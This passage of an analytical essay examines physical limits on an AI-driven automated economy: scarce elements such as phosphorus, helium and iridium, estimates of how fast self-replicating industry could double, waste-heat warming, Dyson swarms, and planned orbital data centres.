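The barrier is still a long way off. In *Second iron age ahead* (1976), Skinner argued that limits on metals would matter more than energy shortages, since people can use little energy without metals. He expected people to be forced back to iron within 35 to 50 years. Fifty years have now passed without this happening. The average grade of copper ore fell from about 2% to 1% in the half-century after 1960, but real copper prices didn't rise. This counts against Skinner's timing, but it doesn't show that there is no barrier.

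### Phosphorus

Phosphorus is the clearest case of an element with no substitute, because every living cell needs it for DNA and for storing and transferring energy. An adult needs about 0.7 g a day, or 0.26 kg a year. The world mines roughly 240 million tonnes of phosphate rock a year, which contains about 4 kg of phosphorus per person, or fifteen times what an adult needs. Most of the excess builds up in soil, washes into rivers, or ends up in manure, sewage and industrial products.

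Resources for the Future's *A Worst Case Approach to Mineral Availability* describes a 1970s claim that known potential supplies of phosphorus would run out before 2100, and criticises such forecasts for confusing different meanings of "supply". A 2010 revision raised estimated reserves to 60 billion tonnes of phosphate rock, 51 billion of them in Morocco, according to Momentum's *Facing Up to Phosphorus* (2011). Researchers have disputed the Moroccan figure. If it is right, reserves contain about 8 billion tonnes of phosphorus, enough for ten billion people for 200 years at today's rate of use per person, or 800 years if each person needed only 1 kg of new phosphorus a year.

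Cutting use that far looks feasible. Phosphorus doesn't escape into the air as a gas, so farmers can return manure to fields, limit erosion and apply fertiliser more precisely. Some Swedish cities require toilets that collect urine separately.

Even without reserves, extracting phosphorus would take fairly little energy. Skinner puts it among the elements that make up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the crust and form their own minerals in many common rocks, so it doesn't face the barrier that copper does. If rock contains 0.05% phosphorus, a kilogram takes two tonnes of rock and, at Skinner's figure for mining and concentrating, 0.63 GJ. Supplying today's 4 kg per person a year would then take 80 watts per person, and supplying 1 kg would take 20 watts. These figures leave out losses and fertiliser production, but doubling them wouldn't change the conclusion. Phosphorus has no substitute, but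 it wouldn't limit a population of anything like ten billion. The concentration of reserves in one country is a more immediate danger than exhaustion.

### Helium

Radioactive decay in rocks produces helium, and some of it collects in natural gas fields. Companies extract about 30,000 tonnes a year, or 3.7 g per person. Once released, helium mixes into the air and eventually escapes to space. An economy that gave up natural gas would also lose its cheapest source of helium, unless companies drilled for helium alone. The US government no longer keeps its old stockpile as a public buffer, having sold the federal helium system to a private company in June 2024, according to the USGS.

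The most important human use of helium is probably cooling the magnets in MRI scanners. A conventional scanner holds around 1,500 litres of liquid helium, or 190 kg, but newer sealed magnets need only about 7 litres. If ten billion people had 50 scanners per million, close to the rate in Japan, filling them would take 95,000 tonnes with the old design and under 450 tonnes with the new one. Hospitals and laboratories can also capture helium that boils off and liquefy it again. Welders can often use argon instead, and weather balloons can use hydrogen. No other substance stays liquid at the temperature of liquid helium, although some newer superconductors don't need to be so cold.

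The air is a last-resort source of helium. It contains about 3.7 billion tonnes, enough to supply ten billion people for 100,000 years at today's rate of 3.7 g per person a year. Helium escapes to space slowly, and an atom typically stays in the atmosphere for something like a million years. Extracting a kilogram would mean processing about 1,400 tonnes of air. Plants that separate oxygen from air use roughly 50 kWh per tonne of air, so a kilogram of helium would take about 250 GJ. That is a lot of energy per kilogram, but supplying 3.7 g a year would take only 30 watts per person. Higher prices would end uses such as party balloons long before hospitals lost access to helium.

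### Iridium

Iridium is the hardest of the three to replace with energy alone. Miners produced about 7 tonnes in 2025, less than a milligram per person, and over 80% came from South Africa, according to *PGM Fact Sheet Iridium* (2026), a report for the platinum industry's trade association, IPA. Almost half goes into electrodes for making chlorine, treating water and plating copper. Other uses include spark plugs, heart pacemakers and crucibles for growing crystals for electronics.

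A higher price does little to increase the supply of iridium, because it is a by-product of mining platinum and palladium. Electric cars could even reduce the supply by lowering demand for palladium, much of which goes into catalytic converters that they don't need. Demand for iridium already exceeds supply, and Johnson Matthey (2026), which refines these metals, expects a shortfall this year as data storage and clean energy use more of it.

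Producing protein from bacteria could make the shortage much worse. Supplying ten billion people would take about 1,250 GW of electrolysers running continuously. One common type needs about 0.4 tonnes of iridium per gigawatt, based on figures in Johnson Matthey's *Recycling and thrifting*. Using only that type would require 500 tonnes, or 70 years of mining. The company expects recycling and designs that use less iridium to lower such totals. Another established type uses nickel instead of iridium.

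Factories already recycle much of the iridium they own. Hardly anyone recovers it from discarded products such as spark plugs, because each plug contains only a few milligrams, but cheap robots could make collecting the plugs worthwhile. IPA also describes some partial substitutes. Ultraviolet light can purify some water, and plants can recoat their electrodes less often, though they then use more energy.

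Ordinary rock would be a poor source of platinum-group metals if ores ran short. South African ores contain 2 to 6 g of these metals per tonne, while the continental crust averages less than 4 mg per tonne for the whole group. People would probably do without iridium, one of these metals, in most products and reserve it for uses such as pacemakers, which need only tiny amounts.

### Whether an AI economy would use up what people need

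In 2026 Damon Binder calculated how much of each element a very large solar system would need. The design uses thin panels based on perovskite (a family of light-absorbing crystals), copper and aluminium conductors, and iron-air batteries, all built as lightly as possible to last a year. The smallest version supplies 18 TW, a little less than the world uses now, and the largest supplies 6 PW and covers all land. The last column shows Binder's reserve figure for each element divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

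| Element (million tonnes) | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 or less | 61 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 69 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
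| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 11,000 TW |

Solar panels that use caesium and iodine would exhaust the reserves of both before supplying 100 TW, or even the 90 TW that ten billion people would need to use energy at the US level. Neither shortage looks like a firm limit, because seawater contains a vast amount of iodine and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. Silicon panels, which make up most of today's market, need neither element, though they take more energy to make.

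Tin becomes a constraint as the system approaches 1 PW. Binder concludes that copper becomes one only once panels cover most of the land. This assumes that miners also find and extract the undiscovered resources, for a total of 5 billion tonnes, which would be enough for about 5.7 PW. With reserves alone, copper would run out at 1.1 PW.

The totals leave out the factories, robots and computers that would use the power. They also assume that the economy recovers the material from each year's worn-out panels. If the 6 PW system lost 1% of its copper each year, replacing the loss would take 53 million tonnes annually, more than twice what the world mines now.

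People's needs range from trivial to substantial, depending on the element. Ten billion people need about 550 tonnes of iodine a year in their diets, and a 100 TW solar system would contain over 16,000 times as much. People could get their iodine from seawater or seaweed even if mines could not supply it. But giving each person 200 kg of copper would take 2 billion tonnes, or 40% of the 5 billion tonnes in ores. That is about two parts in a million of the copper in the whole crust.

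An AI economy that mined the ores first could therefore leave people with copper that takes a hundred times as much energy to produce. People could avoid this by keeping a share of the ore, or by keeping the copper already in their buildings and recycling it well. The AI economy could also use aluminium for more of its wiring. It would need little of the world's phosphorus unless it used batteries that contain it. But it would compete with people for helium and iridium, which chip factories and data storage already use.

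AI competes only mildly with other uses for scarce elements today. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) cites projections that data centres will use over half a million tonnes of copper a year by 2030, up to 2% of world demand. Their share of demand for gallium, a metal used in some chips, could exceed a tenth.

### Asteroids and the Moon

Resources for the Future's *Population and Natural Resource Adequacy* points out that endless material growth must exhaust the Earth unless people can import materials from elsewhere. Asteroids would help most with iridium. Much of the Earth's iridium sank into its core, but stony meteorites contain about half a gram per tonne, more than typical South African ore. A stony asteroid a kilometre across would hold around 750 tonnes of iridium, a century's supply at today's rate of mining. Such imports could make sense fairly early because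 the amounts are so small.

Copper is less promising, because stony meteorites contain only about 0.01%, the same as the ordinary rock in Skinner's calculation, although the copper in meteorites may be easier to separate. Skinner explains that hot water circulating through rock formed many of the Earth's ores. The Moon is dry, so it probably has few rich deposits of scarce metals, but it has plenty of silicon, iron, aluminium and magnesium.

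Those common elements would matter most once the AI economy started building in space. Launching a kilogram from the Moon takes at least 2.9 MJ, compared with 63 MJ from the Earth, so builders would have good reason not to mine the Earth's ores. But if the economy had covered the land with panels first, it could have mined most of the copper by then.

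## How large an automated economy could grow on Earth

Solar panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6 PW, nearly 300 times the world's current energy use. Fusion or fission would need far less land, but their waste heat would warm the planet by 1°C once they released about 0.6 PW. Estimates of how soon an AI economy could grow that large range from a few months to more than a century, depending mostly on whether machines could do every job involved in making more machines.

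### AI's electricity use today

AI still uses very little of the world's energy. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), using IEA estimates, puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kWh), or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Centres built mainly for AI used 155 TWh of this, an average of 18 GW. That is about two watts per person, and roughly 0.1% of the world's energy supply.

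These centres' electricity use grew by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects it to triple by 2030, or grow by about 25% a year. Data centres of all kinds would then use 950 TWh, or 3% of the world's electricity. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) cites about 1,000 TWh from the agency's November outlook.

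Growth has been this fast even though the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. People have used AI more, and for harder tasks. A simple text query takes about 0.3 watt-hours, while asking an AI agent to reason through a task takes around 50.

Other estimates are higher, partly because they cover more chips or assume full load. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full load. The IEA's 18 GW is average use over a year in which the number of chips was growing, and it leaves out AI chips in ordinary data centres. The largest AI developers are growing faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW of capacity by the end of 2026, up to three times as much as a year earlier.

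If AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year, they would use as much power as the whole world does now in about 17 years. At 25% a year, it would take 32 years. But people have to build the power stations and chip factories, and they are already struggling to keep up. The IEA reports shortages of memory chips and grid connections, and a surge in orders for gas turbines. Sustaining such growth for decades would probably require automating construction.

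### How fast capital can reproduce itself

Today, a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workforce gets much less than twice the output, because there aren't enough people to run the extra machines. If robots and AI systems did all the work, the economy could make more workers just as it makes more machines. The speed of growth would then depend on how long its factories, mines and power stations took to duplicate themselves.

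Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates this from US input–output tables covering 398 industries. Binder adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. In an economy that makes only one product, the calculation would be

growth rate = (1 − *a* − *d*) ÷ *b*,

where *a* is the amount of the product used up in making one unit, *d* is the amount needed to replace worn-out equipment, and *b* is the amount of equipment needed to produce one unit a year. If *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5 (invented values), the rate is 0.8 a year.

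With many industries, *a*, *b* and *d* become tables of numbers, and Binder looks for the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together as fast as possible. This maximum rate, called the Von Neumann growth rate, assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. In the best mix, machinery rises from 1% of output in today's US economy to 17%, and construction rises from 5% to 20%.

The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. A rate of 0.8 a year means doubling every 0.87 years, or about ten months. The table covers factories that run around the clock except for maintenance. It starts with labour costing nothing and adds one obstacle at a time.

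| Assumption added | Rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels are replaced | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Owners consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots hardly slows growth because they earn it back so quickly. A robot that replaced labour worth $30 an hour and worked nearly all the time would produce about $260,000 of value a year, so it would earn back Binder's assumed price of $30,000 in six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the rate in the second row would fall to 0.46, which still means doubling every 18 months.

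The current US economy couldn't grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too few machines. Binder estimates that if owners reinvested half of output and new capital took six months to come into use, energy production would take about four years to double the first time and a little over two years to double again.

### From months to weeks

In later calculations, Binder removes things that factories need only because people work there, such as offices. The maximum growth rate is then 1.15 a year with present energy sources, or doubling every seven months. Replacing fossil fuels with electricity from solar farms lowers the rate to 0.48, or doubling every 17 months. Binder gets 0.88 for a similar economy with construction delays, so the 1.15 figure probably doesn't include those delays.

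Solar power slows growth because solar farms take a lot of energy and equipment to build. In Binder's data, a solar-powered electricity industry needs 1.57 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, including everything its suppliers use, so it can't grow faster than 1 ÷ 1.57 = 0.64 a year. The rest of the economy can't outgrow it for long. Fossil fuels avoid this limit for a while, but building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil.

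Much of a solar panel's material is there to make it last 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, this durability is nearly worthless, because after a few years the old panels would supply only a tiny fraction of the power. Binder's lightweight solar power system is therefore designed to last only a year. With power lines 1,000 km long, it would take 10.4 days to produce as much energy as was used to make it.

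The factories need energy too. When growth is fast, they have had little time to spread the energy used to build them over many products. Binder's estimates fit the equation

*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1,

where *g* is the growth rate per day, 10.4 is the payback time in days if factories cost nothing, and 154*g* is the extra time needed to pay for them. Solving it gives *g* = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. Even with up to 12 days of delay every time materials move between factories, the energy system could double in about a month or less.

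This limit applies to the energy system, and the whole economy may grow much more slowly. Binder finds that if every other industry kept today's methods, completely free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, or a doubling every five or six months. Shorter-lived machines, better management and the less capital-intensive methods of earlier decades might have a similar effect. Doubling in weeks would require equally drastic redesigns of robots, vehicles and chip factories, which Binder acknowledges are harder to estimate from physics. The solar power system also relies on a type of panel that nobody makes at scale yet.

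### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a similar process in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They divide it into stages:

| Stage | What changes | Estimated speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-directed human labour | AI tells people how to work more productively | A one-off gain of about tenfold |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots make more robots | First doublings in about a year |
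| Nanotechnology | Tiny machines build almost anything | Doubling in days or weeks |

The tenfold gain in the first stage looks optimistic. It depends on better workers doubling output, better-run firms tripling it, and office workers moving into manual jobs doubling it again. But some firms do better because of their location or the prices they can charge, which AI can't copy everywhere. Binder treats only about a third of the measured productivity gap between factories as closable through better management and technology.

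For the second stage, Forethought divides the value of US manufacturers' equipment by the value they add each year. The 2022 figures are $5.4 trillion and $2.6 trillion (printed as billions in the note, which must be a misprint), so manufacturing would take about two years to replace its own equipment. Working day and night under AI management could shorten this to a year or less.

This is close to Binder's result, but the two estimates aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the method, and Binder's work builds on Arnscheidt's. Both estimates also use data from the same US agency.

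Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Across the economy, costs have tended to halve with about every three doublings of production. If robots followed the same pattern and the first doubling took a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the two after that half a year. The number of robots would grow 256-fold in five years, instead of the eight years it would take at a constant rate.

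The evidence for the third stage is mostly biological. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so physics allows complicated things with brains to multiply that fast. But animals start with food that other organisms have already made, while a robot factory would have to start with ore and build things no animal builds, such as aluminium smelters and computer chips.

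### The case for slower growth

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that automation will speed up growth only gradually. They treat production as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so when machines become much better at most of the tasks, the remaining ones limit total output. In their model, growth accelerates for decades, but output is 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

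A simple version shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose machines do 90% of tasks and people do the other 10%, and the two are hard to substitute for each other:

output = 1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ machine productivity + 0.1 ÷ human productivity).

This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If machines become ten times as productive, output rises 5.3-fold. If they become a thousand times as productive, it rises 9.9-fold. Output cannot rise more than tenfold, however productive machines become. Automating 99% of tasks raises the limit to a hundredfold.

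History supports this view. Computers have become vastly cheaper since the 1950s, yet US income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI will raise the world's energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035.

The limit in the example disappears once machines do every task. Binder assumes full automation, and describes predictions of slow growth as predictions that full automation won't happen. That goes a little too far, since the remaining weak link could also be a permit, a scarce mineral or a chemical reaction that nobody can speed up. But for energy and materials, the only weak links that matter are those in making machines. If people always preferred human hairdressers and priests, that could hold back GDP for a long time without stopping robots from building more solar farms.

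Long construction times slow growth less than one might expect. In a simple model where new capital becomes useful only after a delay, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*g* × delay),

where *r* is the rate without any delay. If *r* is 0.79 and everything takes ten years to approve and build, *g* is 0.16 a year, so the economy still doubles in a little over four years. To bring growth down to today's rates, governments would have to limit how much companies could build, for example by refusing land for new power stations. They might well do so. Binder's fastest cases assume that approvals take no time at all, whereas the IEA reports growing local opposition to data centres even now.

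Limited demand could slow growth just as much. People's energy use has levelled off in most rich countries, and an owner who already has everything they want may see little reason to double the number of steel mills. At Binder's rate of 0.59, owners who reinvested only 5% of the available output would get growth of about 3% a year. The main objection is that rivals might reinvest more. If two countries started out equal, with a maximum rate of 0.8, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years. So demand is likely to slow growth only if countries and companies stop competing or agree on limits.

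Binder's figures make it plausible that a fully automated economy could double in a year or two, but they don't show when full automation will arrive or whether governments will allow such growth. Jones and Tonetti's work is a better guide to the period before machines can do every job in the supply chain, which could last a long time.

### Panels over all the land

Binder's figure of 6 PW for all land averages about 40 watts per square metre. Today's solar farms average about 11, so covering all land with them would supply 1.6 PW.

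Either way, this would leave no room for farms, forests or towns. About 41 million km² of land, including deserts and other barren land, is neither farmed nor forested. Covering it with solar would supply about 1.6 PW with Binder's panels, or 0.45 PW with today's solar farms. That is 20 to 80 times as much energy as the world uses now, though panels would produce less on the parts that are mountain or tundra.

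Covering the oceans with floating solar panels that produce 40 watts per square metre would add another 14 PW. Storms and salt water would make the panels hard to maintain, though, and little light would reach the life below them. Copper ore might also run out before the oceans were covered.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth stays at a steady temperature when it radiates as much energy into space as it absorbs from the Sun. If machines release extra heat, the Earth warms until it radiates that much more.

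The climate feedback parameter gives the amount of extra radiation for each degree of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put it at 1.16 watts per square metre in its 2021 assessment. It would be about 3.2 if nothing but temperature changed, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. The eventual warming is then

warming = added heat ÷ (area of the Earth × feedback parameter).

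The Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10^14 m², so one degree of warming takes

5.1 × 10^14 × 1.16 = 5.9 × 10^14 watts, or about 590 TW.

The IPCC's likely range for the parameter, 0.78 to 1.54, gives anything from 400 to 790 TW.

| Added heat | Per square metre | Eventual warming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 TW (today's energy supply) | 0.04 W | 0.04°C |
| 90 TW | 0.18 W | 0.15°C |
| 590 TW | 1.16 W | 1°C |
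| 1,000 TW | 2.0 W | 1.7°C |
| 6,000 TW | 11.8 W | 10°C |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the parameter would change in a climate that much hotter. All of this warming would add to any from greenhouse gases. Ten billion people each using 100 kW, the generous level, would alone cause more than one degree of warming if all their energy came from fusion or fission.

The amount of warming depends heavily on the energy source. Fusion and fission release heat that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds to the warming, including the heat lost in power stations. A plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts of heat for every watt it supplies.

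A solar panel adds heat to the Earth if it reflects less sunlight than the ground it covers. If it reflects the same amount, the total heat doesn't change, because the electricity it produces becomes heat somewhere else instead of warming the ground. Panels are usually darker than desert sand, so they reflect less. Suppose, for illustration, that a square metre of desert receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight, and that sand reflects 35% of it and a panel 10%. The sand would absorb 130 watts and the panel 180, so a panel that supplies 40 watts of electricity would add 50 watts of heat, including the heat released where the electricity is used.

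| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity | Electricity at 1°C of warming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fission or fusion, one-third efficient | 3 W | 200 TW |
| Fusion, perfectly efficient | 1 W | 590 TW |
| Dark panels on pale desert | 1.25 W | 470 TW |
| Panels that reflect as much as the ground | 0 W | No limit from heat |

The warming in the third row is slightly too high, because clouds and air would have absorbed some of the light that the sand reflected. Panels could also reduce the warming by reflecting the infrared light that they can't turn into electricity. On dark ground, such as former forest, the change in reflection would be small. So waste heat limits nuclear power on Earth much more strictly than solar power, and a solar economy with carefully chosen panels would reach its land limit before its heat limit.

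An AI economy could also offset its waste heat by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and cancelling one degree of warming would mean reducing that by 0.5%. Offsetting 6 PW of nuclear heat would require a 5% reduction, which would leave less light for crops and could change rainfall. Growth could therefore continue past one degree of warming, but from that point the economy would have to manage the climate or accept the damage.

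### How soon growth would reach these limits

The table starts from today's 21 TW and assumes that energy use grows as fast as the economy.

| Growth | Doubling time | Reaches 590 TW | Reaches 6 PW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 113 years | 192 years |
| 0.16 a year (ten-year delays) | 4.3 years | 21 years | 35 years |
| 0.32 a year (owners consume part of output) | 2.2 years | 10 years | 18 years |
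| 0.48 a year (solar, full reinvestment) | 1.4 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| 16 a year (Binder's redesigned energy system) | 16 days | 11 weeks | 18 weeks |

The count begins once machines do nearly all the work and the economy has shifted towards making more of them. In the last row, the warming would come long after the growth that caused it, because the oceans take decades to heat up. Before temperatures rose much, an economy growing that fast could build ten times as much nuclear capacity as the climate could withstand.

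Even if energy use grew by only 3% a year, waste heat would warm Earth by one degree in little more than a century if the energy came from nuclear power. Bottlenecks and regulation could delay these limits by several generations, but any economy whose energy use grows exponentially will eventually have to stop that growth or move some of its machines into space.

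## From sunlight on Earth to the Sun's whole output

The Sun emits about 18 trillion times as much power as people now use, and the Earth catches less than one part in two billion of it. If an economy that had covered the land with solar panels could also build collectors in space, almost all of the Sun's output would still be available to it. Growing from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output would take 44 doublings, which is about 200 years at 15% a year or 44 years at one doubling a year. The collectors would need as much material as a small planet, and their waste heat could make the Earth too hot to live on unless the builders took precautions.

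### The scale in powers of ten

| Source or use | Watts | Doublings from today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World energy supply in 2025 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 0 |
| Ten billion people at the generous level | 10^15 | 5.6 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6 × 10^15 | 8 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 13 |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 44 |
| The Milky Way | about 10^37 | 79 |

The Earth's share of sunlight follows from its radius *R* and its distance from the Sun *d*. The planet blocks a disc of area π*R*², while the light at that distance has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*²:

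share = π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)² = (6,370 km ÷ 299 million km)² = 4.5 × 10^-10.

Multiplying this by the Sun's output gives 1.7 × 10^17 watts, of which the Earth reflects about 30% straight back into space.

The estimate of the galaxy's output is rougher. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts the number of stars in the Milky Way at 250 billion. If they were all as bright as the Sun, their total output would be about 10^38 watts, but most are much dimmer.

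In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by the energy they control. In the usual version, Type I uses all the energy available on its planet, Type II uses its star's whole output, and Type III uses a galaxy's. Humanity is not yet Type I, since its power use is about one eight-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Kardashev calculated that if energy use grew by 1% a year, humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years.

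### How long growth would take

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, update this calculation. At a steady growth rate *r*, energy use reaches a limit after

time = *k* ÷ *r*, where *k* = ln(limit ÷ present use).

For the Sun's output, *k* is 30.6. For the sunlight reaching the Earth, it is 9.1.

| Growth | Sunlight reaching the Earth | The Sun's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
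| 1% a year | 910 years | 3,060 years |
| 3% a year | 303 years | 1,020 years |
| 15% a year | 61 years | 204 years |
| One doubling a year | 13 years | 44 years |

The time a supply lasts under exponential growth rises only with the logarithm of its size, so even an enormous supply adds little time. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a fuel for fusion, to supply today's energy use for 25 billion years. At 15% growth, it would last 147 years. (It couldn't all be used on Earth, because waste heat would bring the planet to the boiling point of water after about 67 years.) A Sun ten times as bright would postpone the limit by only 15 years, while halving the growth rate would postpone it by two centuries.

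The date therefore depends almost entirely on the growth rate, which nobody can predict. Nachtrieb and Smith assume that all energy use grows by 15% a year from the start, a rate they take from the recent growth of data centres, which use only 1.5% of the world's electricity. If data centres alone grew that fast, they would need about 40 years to reach today's total energy use and about 240 years to reach the Sun's output. World energy use grew by just 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024.

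Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth, including expensive electricity, more efficient chips and a shortage of text to train on. The shortage of text would do little to slow robots that build solar collectors. But owners might not want 44 doublings, governments might forbid them, or some step in construction might be hard to speed up. The table assumes constant growth to keep the arithmetic easy, and shows only what would follow from that assumption. Smith works for Blue Origin, a space company that could benefit from the paper's suggestion that collecting solar energy in space is the obvious next step.

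### Taking a planet apart

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1960 that a growing civilisation might surround its star to capture all its light. His example used the mass of Jupiter to make a shell two or three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. Rearranging Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about 800 years, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*. A rigid shell would be unstable, so most later designs are Dyson swarms, made up of many separate collectors in orbit.

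Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm needs far less material. They propose taking Mercury apart and placing the collectors at about its present distance from the Sun. If half of the planet's mass becomes collectors, there is enough for

0.5 × 3.3 × 10^23 kg ÷ 4.2 × 10^22 m² = 3.9 kg per square metre.

That is equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Much of it could be thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells.

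Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much in 79 minutes, but the world's present energy supply would take 2.7 billion years to provide it. Armstrong and Sandberg's solution is to start small and use the power from each batch of collectors to build the next. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, and their assumptions give the following result for the first five years:

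1. The panels receive 9 gigawatts of sunlight and deliver a third of it, or 3 gigawatts.
2. A tenth of this power launches material into space. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, it lifts 33 kg a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years.
3. Half of that material becomes collectors, which cover about 670 square kilometres.

Processing the material and moving the collectors into place takes another five years, but each new square kilometre can then supply the energy to build 670 more. Six rounds of this growth would complete the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the job would take 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four.

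The feedback is convincing, but heat probably makes the schedule unrealistic. If only a tenth of the energy used to lift the material turned into heat on Mercury, and the surface glowed at 1,000 kelvin (K), or about 730°C, the planet would need about 1,300 years to radiate that heat away. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core, but not this one. Extra radiators or lighter collectors would help. Iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs 8 grams per square metre. If struts and converters brought the total to 40 grams per square metre, the builders would need 1% of Mercury, and the heat would take about 22 years to escape.

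The swarm would also need ongoing maintenance. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), describing work by the astronomer Brian Lacki, explains that the collectors need orbits at many different angles to catch light going in every direction. Those orbits cross, so without steering and repairs, collisions would eventually destroy the swarm. This is a smaller problem for an economy with robots everywhere than for a civilisation that has died out.

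*Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* proposes a much more modest plan to build 5.5 billion satellites on Mars and launch them into orbit around it. Within fifty years they would supply 18 TW, about as much as the world used in 2019. Adding that would not quite double today's supply, and reaching the Sun's whole output would take 43 more doublings.

### Data centres in orbit

The first large plans for solar-powered computing in space are under way. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's request to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Marcia Smith, 2026) reports that the company must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035 and the rest by 2040. At least eight other companies have similar plans, but the FCC has approved only SpaceX's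 so far.

Each satellite would provide an average of 120 kW for computing, according to SpaceX's *Starmind* page. A million of them would use 0.12 TW, nearly seven times the average power of AI-focused data centres in 2025 but only 0.6% of the world's energy supply. In its application, quoted in a notice by the FCC (2026), SpaceX called the system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Power use would then have to double about 51 more times to reach the Sun's whole output.

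SpaceX plans to move much faster than the FCC requires. It aims to produce 1 GW of orbital computing a year (more than 6,000 satellites) by late 2027 and 100 GW a year by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11 million square foot Gigasat factory*. For comparison, its Starlink internet service had about 10,500 active satellites in June 2026. Nvidia has designed a compact computer for the satellites, with the first launch planned for 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*.

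The 2030 target looks very ambitious. SpaceX puts the satellites' power at 70 kW per ton, so 100 GW of satellites would weigh about 1.4 million tons. If each rocket carried 100 tons, launching them all in a year would take 39 launches a day. The solar factory planned in Texas (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin*, 2026) could make only about a tenth of the solar cells needed.

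Cooling data centres in orbit is also hard. They need no cooling water, but a vacuum carries no heat away, so satellites have to radiate it. A satellite using 150 kW at its peak would need a 60°C radiator of about 110 square metres, even if both sides gave off heat.

For larger systems, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build the satellites on the Moon, which he told staff would require a lunar factory and a massive catapult (Fortune, 2026). *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites* (ISS Tracker, 2026) reports that his goal is a petawatt of computing in space. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, told Scientific American that manufacturing on the Moon isn't a ludicrous idea. The Moon's weak gravity makes launches much easier. A petawatt would be nearly 50 times the world's present energy supply, but 38 doublings short of the Sun's output.

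Critics worry about collisions, pollution from satellites burning up in the atmosphere, and damage to astronomy. The FCC said that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. These problems arise because the satellites would crowd into a thin layer around the Earth. Orbits around the Sun have far more room, but collectors there could affect the Earth in other ways.

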